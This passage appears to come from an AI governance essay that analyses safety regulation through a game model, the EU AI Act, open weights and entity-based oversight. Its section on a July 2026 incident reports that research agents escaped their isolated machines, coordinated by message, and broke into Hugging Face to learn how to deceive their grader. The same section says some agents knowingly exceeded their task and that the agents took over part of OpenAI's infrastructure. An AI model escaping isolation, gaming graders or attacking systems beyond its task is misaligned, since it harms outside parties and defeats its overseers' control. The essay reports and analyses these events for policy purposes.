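Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, as in the paper's example, and the companies split the revenue equally. With no regulation, a company that adds an amount x of safety gains 0.5x in revenue and pays x², so it earns the most by adding 0.25. The developer and the other company each add this amount, so the product's safety level is 0.50 and each company earns 0.1875.

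Now the regulator requires the firm to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.40, which is below the current 0.50, and requires nothing of the developer. The developer knows that the firm must reach 0.40 however safe the developer's model is. If the developer does no safety work, the firm has to supply all 0.40 itself. That costs the firm 0.16 and brings in 0.20, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer also receives 0.20 and has no costs, so it makes more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the finished product's safety level falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

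The same functions give these results for other rules:

| Rule | Developer supplies | Firm supplies | Final safety | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Firm must reach 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Firm must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Firm must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and firm 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

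With an equal revenue split, the rule backfires only if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below that range, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. Above it, the law requires more safety than the companies would have provided, so the product improves. Laufer and colleagues prove that some backfiring range exists for any fixed split that gives both companies a share. The range is narrower when the developer's share is small, shrinking to 0.45–0.50 if the developer gets 20% of the revenue.

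The loss can also be small. When the companies renegotiate the split to maximise their combined profit, a minimum of 0.49 raises the developer's share from 50% to about 88%, but safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49.

The last row of the table shows why companies might welcome regulation. The developer and the downstream firm would both earn more if each did extra safety work, but once the developer has done its part, the downstream firm is tempted to do less than it promised. A legal minimum for each makes the promise believable. The result also holds in a more complicated version where companies invest in both performance and safety. Across 49,686 simulated games, the rules that backfired were weak and fell mainly on the downstream firm. The rules that raised both companies' profits constrained both about equally.

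The conclusion depends mainly on three assumptions. One is that the firm can make up for any safety work the developer skips. The clinic's software firm can do this for dosing errors by adding a filter or a better prompt, but no prompt can remove knowledge of pathogens from the weights. If the firm can't compensate, a developer that cut its safety work might have no product to sell.

Another assumption is that customers pay for safety. If they didn't, neither company in the simple game would supply any without a rule, and a minimum could only help. The third is that the firm can't switch to another developer. In a competitive market, a developer that stopped its safety work might lose the clinic's business to a rival.

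The game also assumes that a regulator can measure safety perfectly and punish every breach, and nobody has tested its predictions on real AI companies. It gives lawmakers a reason not to leave developers unregulated while setting a minimum safety level for downstream firms that is lower than what the market already delivers. It doesn't count against strict rules on use, although the firm in the fourth row earns nothing, which suggests that such firms would pay for those rules.

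### A break-in before any release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of what followed came from a research model that the company never intended to release. It ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to see the model's full abilities.

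Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. During training in May, agents had already got around both restrictions through a shared service for installing software. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. When heavy agent activity brought the service down in early July, the managers who responded didn't know how significant the earlier behaviour was. They rebuilt the service, which happened to delete the agents' messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

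METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

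The agents worked out the required answers within hours. But their written reasoning shows they expected the grading software to check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise their scores. Some agents noted that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway.

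They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, after agents had also taken over part of its research infrastructure. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

The outside investigation was unusually deep but narrow. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. They covered little beyond the week of 7–13 July, which excluded the earlier training incidents and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI set these limits.

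The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they say the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that when making judgement calls about the text, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

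No customer had deployed the research model, so a law that applied only to customers' use would not have covered it. Laws against hacking might apply, but they take effect after the damage is done and usually require that somebody intended it.

The incident is weaker evidence for rules that require testing before release, because the testing itself went wrong. OpenAI's isolation, monitoring and access controls failed, which are all deployment or runtime controls. A supporter of use-based regulation could therefore reply that OpenAI was using the model and should be regulated like any other deployer. This is a good reply, but accepting it means regulating developers too.

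### How far EU law reaches inside a company

Companies commonly use their models internally before releasing them, sometimes for months. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally six months before releasing it, and cites a METR estimate from early 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. Companies also use these models to help build the next ones. If the law counted only outside customers as deployers, the most capable models would be unregulated for their first months of use.

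It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment, largely because the Act treats models and systems differently. It applies to a system once the provider puts it into service, which can include the provider's own use, but to a general-purpose model only once the provider places it on the market. On a simple reading, a model that never leaves the company isn't on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

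Pistillo finds a more persuasive argument in Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A company that gives its engineers an internal coding agent has arguably done this, since the agent is a system that combines a model with tools and permissions. The Commission's guidelines also list using a model for "internal processes" as an example of placing it on the market.

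Several exceptions narrow this argument:

- **Purely internal processes.** Recital 97 excludes these if they are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.
- **Scientific research.** Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.
- **Testing before release.** Article 2(8), which some lawyers think covers the July tests, excludes work done before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service.

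Apollo Research reads the scientific exception as covering only models trained and deployed specifically for scientific purposes. On this reading, an internal model that also drafted contracts and sorted job applications wouldn't qualify. A model that helps design its successor is a harder case, because a company could call that work either science or product development.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that the EU AI Act may apply to models they keep in-house. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A duty to report escapes shouldn't depend on whether the model was on sale.

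California's SB 53 avoids much of this difficulty by requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. But nothing in the published accounts suggests that the break-in came close to a catastrophe as the law defines it, so a near miss like this could still fall outside the law's main focus.

### When the user holds the weights

Safeguards may not stay in place on open-weight models. Somebody who downloads a model writes the system prompt, decides whether to install a filter or keep logs, and can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. Williams and colleagues therefore expect modifications to pose more risk when a developer has released the weights, especially if the original model is very capable.

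The AI Act gives such models lighter treatment. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* explains that a developer releasing a model under a free and open-source licence needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, unless the model poses systemic risk. The developer in the earlier example, whose model was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold, could publish the weights after meeting those two duties, provided the Commission hadn't designated the model as a systemic risk. No one could learn from either document whether the model could help with a cyberattack.

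This may soon matter more. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as those behind the break-in. If so, people could run similar agents with no isolation or monitoring.

Rules on deployment still work for organisations that operate in the open. If a clinic runs an open-weight model on its own computers, a health inspector can still test its assistant and examine its logs. A criminal gang operates in secret, so the developer's decision to release the weights is close to the last point at which the law can affect what the gang gets.

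There are good arguments against restricting release, however. Howard's warning about liability applies especially to universities, small companies and volunteers, who can't supervise how strangers use a model they've downloaded. Open weights let a clinic keep patients' messages on its own machines and let researchers examine a model without the developer's permission. They also reduce dependence on a few large companies. And a national ban would achieve little if developers elsewhere published equally capable models.

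Howard's objection is strongest against making developers liable for every misuse. It is weaker against requiring them to check a very capable model for a short list of severe dangers before publishing it. Developers would have to assume that users will remove the model's safeguards. At the price Brundage and colleagues estimate, a basic outside audit would be too expensive for a volunteer project but affordable for a company that can train a model near the EU's threshold. The check should compare the new model with those people can already download. If the new model adds a dangerous ability, the developer could filter the training data or keep the weights private. In small models, the effect of filtering survives a fair amount of later tuning.

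### When the companies are in different countries

Suppose the clinic is in Dublin, its software firm in Toronto and the model's developer in San Francisco. On paper, the AI Act can apply to all three. It covers deployers located in the EU and companies that put systems or models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers if their system's output is used in the EU. Pistillo points out that this could include an American company that runs an internal system in the United States and sends the results to its staff in Europe.

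Enforcement is less even. An Irish inspector can visit the clinic but has no right to enter the developer's office in San Francisco. The EU's main leverage over the developer is the European market, because the Commission can restrict sales there and base fines on worldwide turnover. That is a serious threat to a company with millions of European customers, but it does little to deter an anonymous group that posts modified weights online, or a foreign fraudster who uses them to write to the clinic's patients.

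An advantage of deployment rules is that any country can regulate its own hospitals and banks, wherever their models come from. Kenya's health ministry could require every AI medical assistant to pass a dosing test. It would have more trouble making a developer in San Francisco hand over its test results or keep an old version available, because the developer could leave a small market like Kenya.

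A developer's home country can also cut off deployers elsewhere, as the American directive of June 2026 did. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* advises other governments to gain leverage through their own AI industries and regulations, and to prepare for American export controls. Its suggestions include making sure businesses can easily switch to non-American models running in non-American data centres.

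A deployment rule could require hospitals to have such a fallback. To switch, the clinic would need to repeat its dosing tests on the replacement and perhaps rewrite the prompt. The most dependable fallback would be an open-weight model that the hospital had already downloaded, because no foreign government could switch it off. Governments that want independence from foreign suppliers will therefore find it hard to also place tight limits on open weights.

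### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) respond to the debate over whether to regulate models or their uses by proposing that laws on frontier AI cover large developers as organisations instead. Bank regulators do something similar when they supervise a bank's controls and management as well as its individual loans.

The July break-in shows the appeal of regulating the company rather than the model. To apply its model rules, the EU has to decide whether a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell was "placed on the market". An inspector with authority over the company could skip that question and ask how it isolates agents, who reads the alarms, and why a warning in May didn't reach the people handling the outage in July. These were weaknesses in the organisation, so they would have endangered the next model too.

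An entity-based rule also works better as technology changes. A developer can't escape it by training slightly below a compute threshold and adding tools afterwards, and a small firm that fine-tunes another company's model stays outside it. The safety management system proposed in Fortune would suit this approach, since continuous evaluation is something a company does rather than a property of one model.

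Laws in California, New York and Illinois already base their main duties on the developer's revenue, although California and Illinois also use a compute threshold.

The main difficulty is choosing which companies to cover. Revenue is easy to check, but a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a powerful model before it sells anything. A threshold based on AI research spending would catch that start-up, but accountants would have to agree on what counts, and a company could move some of the work to a subsidiary or partner. Either measure could miss a small team that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model. A government could keep the power to designate such a team, as the EU can designate models below its threshold, but officials would first have to know that the team existed.

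Supervising a company also doesn't control what others do with its model weights once they are public, and it is difficult when the company is abroad. American officials could inspect OpenAI's offices, while Kenyan officials would depend on what the Americans chose to share. A regulator in close contact with a few companies may also become sympathetic to them, particularly if it relies on their staff for expertise.

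Supervising the developer also does not replace rules for the organisations that use its models. An inspector could find excellent security and careful testing at the developer in San Francisco on the same day that the clinic in Dublin puts an old leaflet back in the assistant's folder.
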